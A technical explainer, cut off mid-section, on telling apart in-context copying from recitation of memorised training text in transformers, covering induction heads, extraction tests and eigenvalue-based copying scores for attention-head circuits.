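# Detecting memorised-text copying in transformer attention heads

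## What is the difference between copying from the prompt and reciting training text?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its output sometimes repeats existing text word for word. Repeating words from the prompt (the text a user gives the model) or from what the model has already written is called in-context copying. In recitation, which much of the literature calls regurgitation, the model draws on its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, to reproduce training text that is in neither the prompt nor its earlier output. Most current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017, and researchers have traced a good deal of in-context copying in transformers to units called attention heads. They can identify some of these heads by examining the weights, without running the model. Whether examining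 the weights can also expose recitation depends on how far the two behaviours rely on the same mechanisms.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and a model that has to continue it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a series of additions. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here there are nine, counting the full stop. A table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The model then passes the residual stream through a stack of layers. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each layer adds to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ twice:

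$$m_i = x_i + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = m_i + \mathrm{MLP}(m_i)$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads. A head lets one position read information from earlier positions. It gives each position a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and adds a transformed mixture of what it has read to the current position. The QK circuit determines where a head attends and the OV circuit determines what it writes; each is a product of weight matrices. The MLP layer transforms each position separately. Because every component only adds to the residual stream, a head can read what another head wrote many layers earlier. The analysis in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) relies on this property.

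In a model that has learned to copy, a head in an early layer records at the third position, "sat", that the previous token was "cat". At the ninth position, the second "cat", a head in a later layer attends to the third position because that record matches the current token, and it writes a vector that makes "sat" more likely. Meanwhile, the MLP layers might boost words that often follow "cat" in English generally, such as "is". After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the ninth position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. If that is "sat", the program running the model appends it to the text and repeats the computation to get "on", then "the", then "mat".

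The step from the last vector to the logits is linear, so the logit of "sat" is a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. A head's term shows how much that head directly raised or lowered the logit, but does not include its indirect effect through later components that use its output.

Ablation detects both kinds of effect. The experimenter removes or replaces a component's output, then runs the model to see what the model can no longer do. The replacement may be a vector of zeros, the component's average output over many texts, its output on another text, or its output on a noisy version of the same text. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can push later layers into states that never arise in normal use, so a collapse in performance need not mean that the component did the job in question. Ablation can also make an important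 head seem unimportant, because later components sometimes compensate for its absence.

A control helps show whether zeroing heads has simply damaged the model in general. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, as in the cat example. With the output of all these heads set to zero, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance, and a model of 3 billion did much worse than before. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect on performance.

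### One prompt for copying, another for recitation

To isolate in-context copying, researchers feed a model a string of random tokens twice. A short example is "harp seven moss under tin harp seven moss under", where the right continuation is "tin". Training data doesn't help here, because five random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $3 \times 10^{23}$ different strings, and this one almost certainly never appeared in the training data. The model can't predict the first half of the prompt, but the first half fully determines the second.

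*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. This rule works on random sequences because it applies to any pair of tokens.

Models often copy using induction heads, but they can copy well with only a few. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with models that have a module built for copying. On random sequences of length 128, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the modified models had 4, yet the modified models copied better. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies. Models can also copy meaningful text by another route.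 In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words, whereas ordinary induction heads copy single tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied exactly.

To elicit recitation, the prompt must contain the beginning of a text from the model's training data and leave out the rest. A blog post from Stanford AI Lab uses the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, up to the words "perfectly normal". Most models with around seven billion parameters continue with "thank you very much". None of those four words occurs in the prompt, so a head that copies from earlier positions cannot supply them, and the phrase has to come from the weights.

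When a model recites training text, the prompt still matters as a cue. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, using greedy decoding, produced the first 25 digits of π when prompted with "3.14159". It got 799 digits right when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159", and 824 when the prompt also included the first digits of e.

There is some evidence that an intervention can switch a model between the two sources. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) changed models' internal vectors at chosen layers while the models answered questions with a passage in the prompt. They could make a model answer from the passage or from its weights instead. Inducing copying was easy and worked at many positions in the input, but restoring recall was fragile. The answers were short facts, so the results may not hold for long recited passages.

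Many real documents mix the two cases. Suppose a model has memorised a song and the prompt contains only its first line. The first chorus can come only from the weights. By the second chorus, the words are already in the model's output, so an induction head can copy them even if the model had never seen the song in training. An exact match over the whole lyric therefore doesn't show which parts were recited and which were copied. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) discarded any prompt that already contained the first eight tokens of the continuation, but this doesn't rule out copying from earlier in the output.

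### Memorisation, extraction and extractability

Lawyers and computer scientists use the word "memorisation" in several senses. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, propose definitions for both professions:

- A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model, by any means.
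- Regurgitation happens when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended.
- Extraction is regurgitation that a user brings about on purpose.

Memorisation is a property that a model acquires in training, while regurgitation and extraction happen when it generates text. A model can have memorised a passage even if no prompt tried so far has made it output that passage.

Most experimenters measure recitation with a variant of one test. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context, usually shortened to k-extractable, if some string of k tokens precedes it in the training data and the model, given those k tokens, produces it under greedy decoding. In the paper's example, a training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If a model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable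 with four words of context.

Much of the work on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and many saved checkpoints (copies from partway through training), sets k at 32 and requires the next 32 tokens to match. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) also scores partial matches by the share of tokens that agree position by position. If the true text is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom.", seven of the ten tokens agree and the score is 0.7. Only a score of 1 counts as memorised. That cut-off is a convention. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies it to Pythia models of several sizes, but questions whether such a strict requirement makes a robust definition.

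With greedy decoding, the test takes little compute but misses some memorised passages. For example, a model might give the correct token a probability of 0.99 at 49 positions in a 50-token passage. At the remaining position, it gives the correct token 0.45 and another token 0.50. Greedy decoding picks the other token, so the test records a failure. Yet sampling tokens according to the model's probabilities would reproduce the whole passage word for word more than one time in four. For this reason, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) treats greedy extraction as an underestimate of memorisation.

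### When an exact match is not memorisation

Success on the test is stronger evidence than failure. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes a wide consensus that successful greedy extraction of known training data is evidence of memorisation, because memorisation is the simplest explanation. The Stanford AI Lab post gives a counterexample. The prompt comes from a list of medical abbreviations and breaks off after "AST: aspartate aminotransferase (i.e. SGOT:". Pythia 6.9B continues with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase", then starts an entry for ALT in the same layout. The continuation exactly matches a training document, and the sequence occurs only once in the training data, so it looks as though the model memorised the text after training on it once.

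The researchers then gave the same prompt to an earlier checkpoint, saved before training had reached that document, and it produced the same continuation. The model therefore did not need this document to write the text. The prompt does not say what SGOT stands for, so the model must have learned that elsewhere, but it could copy the layout from the ALT entry in the prompt. A model can thus produce an exact match by combining general knowledge with a pattern in the prompt, without having memorised the passage.

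The AST example is not an isolated case. Huang and colleagues examined by hand the rare training sequences that Pythia 6.9B appeared to have memorised. They classed 54% as templates whose variable parts the prompt usually supplies, and 21% as variants of other texts. Another 17% followed a pattern such as counting or repetition. One of these is a list of font files in which "batang14.bdf batang14b.bdf" is followed by the same pair of names with 16, then with 18. The remaining 8%, including the AST example, combined frequent phrases by a rule visible in the prompt. Some of these sequences may be more common in the training data than a search for exact strings suggests.

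The same team also tested a single exposure directly by putting a new sequence into one training batch and continuing training for 200 steps. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9B model could then reproduce at most about 12 tokens of the sequence, or about 5 when its words were in random order. Larger batches weakened the effect, and Pythia's actual training used batches of 1,024.

Determining whether a model memorised a text requires knowing what it would have written had it never seen that text. Training a second model without the text would show this, but takes a lot of compute. An earlier checkpoint, where one exists, is a substitute that takes less. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares training texts with similar texts from outside the training data. Given ordinary Wikipedia prefixes, OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training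 data, reproduced the next ten tokens about 24% as often for passages it had never seen as for passages from its training set. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length were therefore false positives.

They also asked the instruction-tuned version of the model to repeat passages from the prompt, using 3,000 from the training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It repeated both kinds equally often. A tester who had used only training passages would have seen a high success rate and might have mistaken copying from the prompt for extraction of memorised text.

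### The use of a test that needs only the weights

The distinction matters in copyright lawsuits. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over outputs that reproduced long stretches of its articles when the prompt contained only the beginning. OpenAI replied that such prompts were misuse. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of protected song lyrics, while an English court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the pictures in its training data. Recitation also raises privacy problems when the text is someone's phone number or medical record.

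Extraction tests work poorly for these purposes when the developer has not published the training data. The tester needs candidate passages to try, and Cooper and Grimmelmann note that researchers studying commercial systems often have to use proxies for the training data because they do not know what it contains. Even when the data is available, testing all of it takes a lot of compute. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* estimates that running the full training set through a model once takes about a third of the compute used to train it, so checking seven checkpoints takes more compute than the training did.

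Anyone who has the weights could avoid both difficulties with a weights-only screen, which scores attention heads without running the model on any text. The existing scores, based on the eigenvalues of a head's weight matrices, identify heads that copy. But Olsson and colleagues point out that an induction head applies one rule to whatever tokens the context contains and stores no table of particular phrases. An auditor who finds such a head learns that the model can repeat its prompt, but would need separate evidence to link the head to any specific training text.

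## How does an eigenvalue score show that an attention head copies?

An attention head's OV circuit determines what the head writes once it has attended to a token. In a transformer with one layer of heads and no MLP layers, this circuit amounts to a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If a head copies, the entries where a token's row meets its own column are mostly positive. The table is too large to read in full, with about 2.5 billion entries for one head of GPT-2 Small, so the eigenvalue copying score condenses it to one number between -1 and 1.

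### The OV circuit as a table of tokens

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, obtained the table by multiplying the four matrices that lie between an attended token and the logits. In GPT-2 Small they do the following:

- The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns the token into a vector of 768 numbers.
- The head's value matrix $W_V$ reduces this vector to 64 numbers, which are all that the head can carry from one position to another.
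- The head's output matrix $W_O$ expands the 64 numbers to 768 again, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.
- The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into 50,257 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

Let $t_j$ stand for the token at position $j$, written as a column of 50,257 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head's direct contribution to the logits at position $i$ is then

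$$W_U W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V W_E\, t_j \;=\; \sum_j A_{ij}\, M t_j, \qquad M = W_U W_O W_V W_E.$$

The attention weights are scalars, so they can move to the front, and the four matrices combine into the table $M$. Multiplying $M$ by $t_j$ picks out one column. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is how much the head raises the logit of token $a$ when it attends only to token $b$.

Suppose that in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head at the second "cat" gives "sat" a weight of 0.9, and that the entry of $M$ in the row and column for "sat" is 4. The head then adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the logit of "sat". This multiplies the odds of "sat" against any token whose logit the head doesn't change by about 37.

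The diagonal of $M$ contains each token's effect on its own logit. The off-diagonal entries contain its effect on the logits of other tokens, such as another form of the same word or a word that often follows it.

A token's column is the same whichever position attends to it. Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this in their one-layer models. If a head raises the probability of "mind" to complete "keep … in mind" and of "bay" to complete "keep … at bay", the column for "keep" contains both, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They describe this as a kind of bug, though probably a good trade for the model overall.

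### Eigenvectors as sets of tokens

An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of numbers $v$, one for each token and not all zero, that $M$ only rescales:

$$Mv = \lambda v.$$

The factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For an example small enough to work by hand, take a vocabulary of two tokens, "dog" and "dogs", and a head with the table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Attending to "dog" or "dogs" raises that token's logit by 2 and the other's by 1. The eigenvector $(1, 1)$ has eigenvalue 3. If the head reads one unit of each token, both logits rise by 3, so the two tokens form a set that raises its own members' logits. The other eigenvector, $(1, -1)$, has eigenvalue 1. If the head reads one unit more of "dog" and one unit less of "dogs", the logit of "dog" rises by 1 and that of "dogs" falls by 1, so the head also preserves the difference between the two tokens.

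In a real vocabulary, an eigenvector usually has positive numbers for some tokens and negative numbers for others. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of these as two sets, such as singular and plural words. If the eigenvalue is positive, tokens in each set raise the logits of their own set and lower those of the other. A set can also be narrow, such as the spellings of one word with and without a capital letter or leading space.

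A negative eigenvalue means that reading a set of tokens lowers that set's logits. Elhage and colleagues also found heads inside the residual stream that had large negative eigenvalues and attended mainly to the current token. These heads may delete information that the model no longer needs.

Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which come in pairs such as $2 + i$ and $2 - i$. This happens when the matrix rotates vectors as well as stretching them. Reading one set of tokens then changes the logits of a different set.

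### From eigenvalues to a score

The demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining the internals of language models, gives the copying score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

For a complex eigenvalue $a + bi$, the absolute value is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still enlarge the denominator, which pulls the score towards zero. The notebook describes the formula as a bit of a hack, but reports that it works well in practice.

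If each token raises its own logit by 2 and doesn't change the others, every eigenvalue is 2 and the score is 1. If each token lowers its own logit by 2 instead, every eigenvalue is -2 and the score is -1. The score doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so a head that raises each token's own logit by 0.002 also scores 1, even though it hardly influences the output. The score also doesn't depend on where the head attends, which the QK circuit determines.

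A variant counts eigenvalues instead of adding them up. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why models contradict documents supplied in the prompt, describes the test as the proportion of positive eigenvalues. The two versions can disagree. If a head has one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of -0.5, the eigenvalues sum to 5.5 and their absolute values sum to 14.5, so the ordinary score is 0.38, which suggests weak copying, but the proportion of positive eigenvalues is only 0.1. Weighting by size makes sense because an eigenvalue close to zero has almost no effect on the logits, but it lets one strongly copied set of tokens outweigh many sets that the head mildly suppresses.

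### Computing the score without building the table

A GPT-2 Small head passes everything it moves through 64 numbers, so $M$ has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues and at least 50,193 zero ones. The zeros don't affect the ordinary score, but the counting variant must exclude them because otherwise even a perfect copying head could score only 0.13%.

The non-zero eigenvalues can be found from a much smaller matrix. Split $M$ into $A = W_U W_O$, which has 50,257 rows and 64 columns, and $B = W_V W_E$, which has 64 rows and 50,257 columns. Then $M = AB$, and the product in the other order,

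$$BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O,$$

is only 64 by 64. The two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues. To see why, suppose $ABv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda$ not zero, and let $w = Bv$. Then

$$BA\,w = B(ABv) = \lambda Bv = \lambda w,$$

so $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $BA$ too. The vector $w$ cannot be zero, because $Aw = \lambda v$ and $v$ is not zero. The same argument works in the other direction. A matrix with 4,096 entries therefore gives exactly the same score as one with about 2.5 billion.

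The whole computation for GPT-2 Small, with its 12 layers of 12 heads, goes as follows:

1. Load the weights, and fold the fixed parts of the model's normalisation steps into the neighbouring matrices.
2. Multiply $W_E$ by $W_U$ to get a 768 by 768 matrix. All the heads use the same one, so this step happens once.
3. For each head, multiply $W_V$, the matrix from step 2 and $W_O$, in that order, to get a 64 by 64 matrix.
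4. Find its 64 eigenvalues.
5. Divide their sum by the sum of their absolute values.
6. Rank the heads by score, or choose a cut-off above which a head counts as a copying head.

TransformerLens does this for all 144 heads in a few seconds. Nothing in the mathematics supplies the cut-off in step 6.

Swapping the order of the matrices is safe when computing eigenvalues or their sum, but it can change other properties of the product. After publication, Elhage and colleagues discovered that their software had also made this swap when computing the Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size that depends on the order. The error distorted one diagram of how heads in different layers interact, but did not affect the eigenvalue results. They published a corrected version of the diagram.

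### Ten copying heads out of twelve

Elhage and colleagues applied the eigenvalue test to a one-layer model with 12 attention heads and no MLP layers. They judged that 10 of the 12 heads were "significantly copying", which matched what they found when they read the largest entries in the OV and QK tables.

Those entries also show that the copying heads raised the logit of the token they attended to and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The heads attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. Some copying was less direct. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may have a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space, but split "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph into "R" and "alph". Some heads at "R" attended back to " Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph". A person would call this copying a name, but the effect lies off the diagonal because the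 head raises a different token from the one it reads.

To interpret a result of 10 out of 12, we need to know how an untrained head would score. Elhage and colleagues compared their heads with Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. On average, these matrices have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of their eigenvalues are complex. An OV circuit is a product of several matrices, so its eigenvalues might be distributed differently, but the OV circuits in their randomly initialised model had a similar distribution.

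Random matrices produce only small scores. The eigenvalues of a 64 by 64 Ginibre matrix scatter almost evenly over a disc centred on zero, and the score has a standard deviation of only about 0.02. A score near 1 therefore shows that training has shaped the head's OV circuit. The comparison with random matrices cannot establish that the head copies in every sense of the word. The 2021 result relies on the team's inspection of the weights for that, and it covers a dozen heads in one small model.

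### Positive eigenvalues without copying

Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it reads. A table for two tokens is enough to show this:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2.5 \\ 1.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here 2, and multiply to its determinant, here $3 \times (-1) - (-2.5) \times 1.5 = 0.75$. They are therefore 1.5 and 0.5, and the score is 1. Yet when the head attends to the second token, it lowers that token's logit by 1.

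The eigenvectors explain how this can happen. They are $(5, 3)$ for the eigenvalue 1.5 and $(1, 1)$ for 0.5, and they point in nearly the same direction, about 14 degrees apart. To write the second token in terms of them, one has to subtract one from the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = 2.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} - 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix halves the first part and multiplies the second by 1.5. The subtracted part now outweighs the other, and the result is $(-2.5, -1)$.

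If these two tokens were the entire vocabulary, the second would still become more probable, because probabilities depend only on differences between logits and the first token's logit falls further, by 2.5. In a real vocabulary, the second would become less probable relative to every token whose logit the head doesn't change.

This cannot happen if $M$ is symmetric, meaning that each token affects another exactly as much as the other affects it. A symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive has only positive numbers on its diagonal, because its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles. But training doesn't force an OV circuit to be symmetric.

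The eigenvalues of a matrix sum to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The numerator of the copying score is therefore the total effect of all tokens on their own logits, and the score is positive exactly when the average effect is positive. This is why Elhage and colleagues say that positive eigenvalues mean a matrix is "copying on average". In the example, the average is $(3 - 1)/2 = 1$, although one of the two tokens lowers its own logit.

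### Other tests of the same table

The trace can also serve as a test, but it depends on the scale of the weights, so a head with large weights and only a slight tendency to copy may have a large trace. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the individual numbers on the diagonal, and considered measuring how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit. A looser, top-k version of this test passes a token if its own logit is among the k that rise most, which allows for variants of a word with a capital letter or a leading space.

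The following two-token tables show how the tests can come apart. The last column applies the strict top-k test, with k equal to 1.

| Rows of the table | Eigenvalues | Copying score | Positive real eigenvalues | Trace | Tokens that raise their own logit | Tokens that raise their own logit most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2, 2 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| (-2, 0) and (0, -2) | -2, -2 | -1 | 0 of 2 | -4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
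| (3, -2.5) and (1.5, -1) | 1.5, 0.5 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| (1, 3) and (3, 1) | 4, -2 | 0.33 | 1 of 2 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| (2, -1) and (1, 2) | 2 + i, 2 - i | 0.89 | 0 of 2 | 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

In the fourth table, each token raises its own logit but raises the other's three times as much. The diagonal looks like copying, although the head mainly swaps the tokens. In the fifth, both tokens pass the strict top-k test, but the eigenvalues are complex, so the number of positive real eigenvalues is zero. Anyone using the counting variant has to decide whether to include complex eigenvalues with a positive real part.

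The tests also measure different kinds of copying. In models slightly larger than the one with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and verb forms. Such a head might attend to "dogs" and raise the logits of plural words. It can have a large positive eigenvalue for the contrast between singular and plural, yet fail the top-k test because "dogs" gains no more than hundreds of other plurals. Whether this counts as copying depends on the purpose of the test, and the top-k test comes closer to measuring word-for-word repetition.

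The tests broadly agreed in the one-layer model. Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue statistic as a working measure, but said it was imperfect and that none of the alternatives was clearly a robust definition either.

Sun and colleagues replaced the eigenvalue score with an estimate when they scored the 1,024 heads of Llama2-7B, because they considered finding the eigenvalues of such large matrices too computationally demanding. The reordering in the algorithm above avoids this problem by reducing the matrix for each head of this model to 128 by 128. Their estimate combines two rankings, one of which uses the absolute value of the trace. In that ranking, a head that strongly suppresses the tokens it reads can rank as high as one that strongly copies them.

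The other ranking uses Gershgorin discs, regions of the complex plane that together must contain all the eigenvalues. Each disc is centred on a diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. For the table with rows (3, -2.5) and (1.5, -1), the discs cover the real numbers from 0.5 to 5.5 and from -2.5 to 0.5. They allow a negative eigenvalue, although both eigenvalues are positive. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each radius is a sum of 31,999 numbers, so the discs are likely to be even less informative about the eigenvalues' signs. The resulting score differs from the eigenvalue copying score, so findings based on one do not necessarily apply to the other.

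### What changes in deep models

In a one-layer model without MLP layers, $M$ describes a head's entire effect on the logits, apart from normalisation and constant terms. In a deep model, it describes only the route from the attended token's embedding, through the head, straight to the logits. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead because, they wrote, eigenvalue analysis is much more complicated in large models with MLP layers.

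**Layer normalisation.** Before a layer reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation, and applies learned weights and biases. The division scales each vector by a positive number that depends on the vector. The other steps are fixed operations, so software can fold them into the neighbouring matrices. At the final normalisation, before the unembedding, the division scales all the logits at one position equally and leaves the score unchanged.

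On the head's input side, normalisation can scale different tokens differently, which is equivalent to multiplying the columns of $M$ by different numbers. This can change the score a lot. For example, tripling the second column of the table with rows (3, -2.5) and (1.5, -1) gives the rows (3, -7.5) and (1.5, -3). The eigenvalues become $1.5i$ and $-1.5i$, and the score falls from 1 to 0, although no entry changes sign. A symmetric table with positive eigenvalues would keep its score of 1 under any such rescaling.

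If the model doesn't add position information to the embeddings, each token's scale in the first layer is fixed, so Elhage and colleagues could apply it to the embedding matrix in advance. In later layers, the scale varies with the surrounding text, so it can't be determined from the weights alone.

By the time a head in the second layer or later reads "sat", the first MLP layer has added its output to the vector. If the head depends on that output, a score based on $W_E$ describes an input the head never receives. MLP layers are nonlinear, so they can't be folded into a matrix product as attention heads can.

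A partial remedy is to run every token in the vocabulary through the first MLP layer alone and use the resulting vectors in place of $W_E$. This is possible because that layer processes each position separately. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. For GPT-2 Small, this takes 50,257 short computations but no text, so the test still depends only on the weights. These vectors leave out what the first layer's attention heads add from other positions and everything that later layers add.

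**Combinations of heads.** A head can also pass on the output of an earlier head. Multiplying the two heads' value and output matrices gives the pair's OV circuit, which neither head's score measures. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found that removing the contribution of such pairs from a two-layer model made its predictions only slightly worse, but they expected the pairs to matter more in larger models.

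In many newer models, several heads in a layer share a value matrix, but each has its own output matrix. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, has 16 heads but only eight value matrices in each layer. The score still works for each head, as long as the software pairs each output matrix with the right value matrix. Scoring the shared value matrix alone would make no sense, because the heads that share it can use the same information in opposite ways. If one head's output matrix is the negative of another's, their scores have the same size but opposite signs.

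### Leaving out the embedding matrices

A common shortcut drops $W_E$ and $W_U$ and uses the eigenvalues of $W_O W_V$, which are the same as those of the 64 by 64 matrix $W_V W_O$ apart from zeros. This tests whether a head writes into the residual stream in the same directions it reads from, whereas the full version tests whether the head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. The two versions would agree exactly if $W_E W_U$ were a positive multiple of the identity matrix.

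In a trained model, the unembedding does not simply reverse the embedding, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The direct path $W_U W_E$ also helps the model predict which token follows the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". They found that embeddings and unembeddings share only some directions in the residual stream. A head might faithfully pass on a vector in a direction that $W_U$ ignores. It would then score highly on the shortcut without directly raising any logit.

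However, the shortcut doesn't assume that a head in a late layer reads raw token embeddings. It may better describe how such a head moves information within the model, though it describes the effect on the output less well.

The TransformerLens notebook computes both versions for every head in GPT-2 Small and reports that they are "highly (but not perfectly!) correlated". It gives no explanation for a few clear outliers. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) relied on this correlation when they used the shortcut on Qwen3-0.6B. A correlation across the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small is weak evidence that the shortcut works on a model with 28 layers, a different design and different training. Tan, Huang and colleagues did not find the link between copying scores and the use of retrieved documents that Sun and colleagues had reported for Llama2-7B. The models may really differ, but the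 mismatch could also come from the scores, because Sun and colleagues estimated theirs from traces and discs, while Tan, Huang and colleagues left out the embeddings.

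## What does the query-key circuit add to the score?

The QK circuit determines where a head attends, which the eigenvalue copying score does not measure, so two heads can both score 1 and behave very differently. A head that attends to the first token of the text from every position only raises that token's logit, while one that attends to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token can repeat a whole passage.

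### The QK circuit as a table of tokens

A head computes where to attend from two short vectors at each position. Its query matrix $W_Q$ turns the residual stream into a query, and its key matrix $W_K$ turns it into a key. The attention score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j.$$

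The softmax function then turns the scores at position $i$ into attention weights that add up to one. In the first layer, leaving aside normalisation and position information, each $x$ is a token's embedding. Elhage and colleagues could therefore write the score as an entry in a table of tokens:

$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top S\, t_j, \qquad S = W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E.$$

The entry of $S$ in row $a$ and column $b$ is the score that a head at token $a$ gives to an earlier token $b$. The reordering that shrinks the OV table also works here, so the non-zero eigenvalues of $S$ for GPT-2 Small are those of the 64 by 64 matrix $W_K W_E W_E^\top W_Q^\top$.

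The eigenvalues of $S$ add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which are each token's score for another copy of itself. If the eigenvalues are mostly positive, tokens tend to give high scores to earlier copies of themselves or to similar tokens, while mostly negative eigenvalues mean that tokens tend to give such copies low scores. Complex eigenvalues can occur only when $S$ is asymmetric, for example when "Smith" gives "Dr" a high score but "Dr" gives "Smith" a low one.

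The QK score can change even when a head's attention stays the same. Attention weights depend only on the differences between entries in each row of the QK table, so adding a constant to a whole row changes the eigenvalues without changing where the head attends. In a table with rows (2, 3) and (3, 2), each token attends more to the other than to itself, yet the eigenvalues are 5 and -1 and the score is 0.67. Subtracting 2.5 from every entry leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 0 and -1 and the score falls to -1. Subtracting each row's average before computing the eigenvalues would remove this ambiguity. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that QK weights for different queries are not comparable and there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

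### How an induction head finds the next token

An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with A for "cat" and B for "sat", the two heads predict B as follows:

1. At B's position, a previous-token head in an early layer attends one place back and writes a transformed copy of A's embedding, which records that A came before B.
2. The induction head's key matrix reads this record, so the key at B's position describes A. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition.
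3. At the second A, the head's query describes the current token, which is also A. The query matches the key at B's position, and the head attends there.
4. The head's OV circuit copies B by raising its logit.

If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches. In that case, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

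The score in step 3 comes from a composed table,

$$C = W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O^{p} W_V^{p}\, W_E,$$

where $p$ marks the previous-token head's matrices. A column of $C$ now stands for the token before the attended position. Positive eigenvalues mean that the head attends to positions whose preceding token resembles the current one.

This table is only one term of the full attention score. In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, a second-layer head's query and key can each draw on the original embedding or any of the 12 first-layer heads, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms. The later head's query can also read an earlier head's output (Q-composition), and so can its value vector (V-composition). Models that store positions in the residual stream can also do induction in a way that a test for K-composition would miss. An early head can look up the position of the previous A, and a later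 head can then attend to the position after it.

### Measuring composition

To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of an earlier head's output a later head reads. For K-composition the measure is

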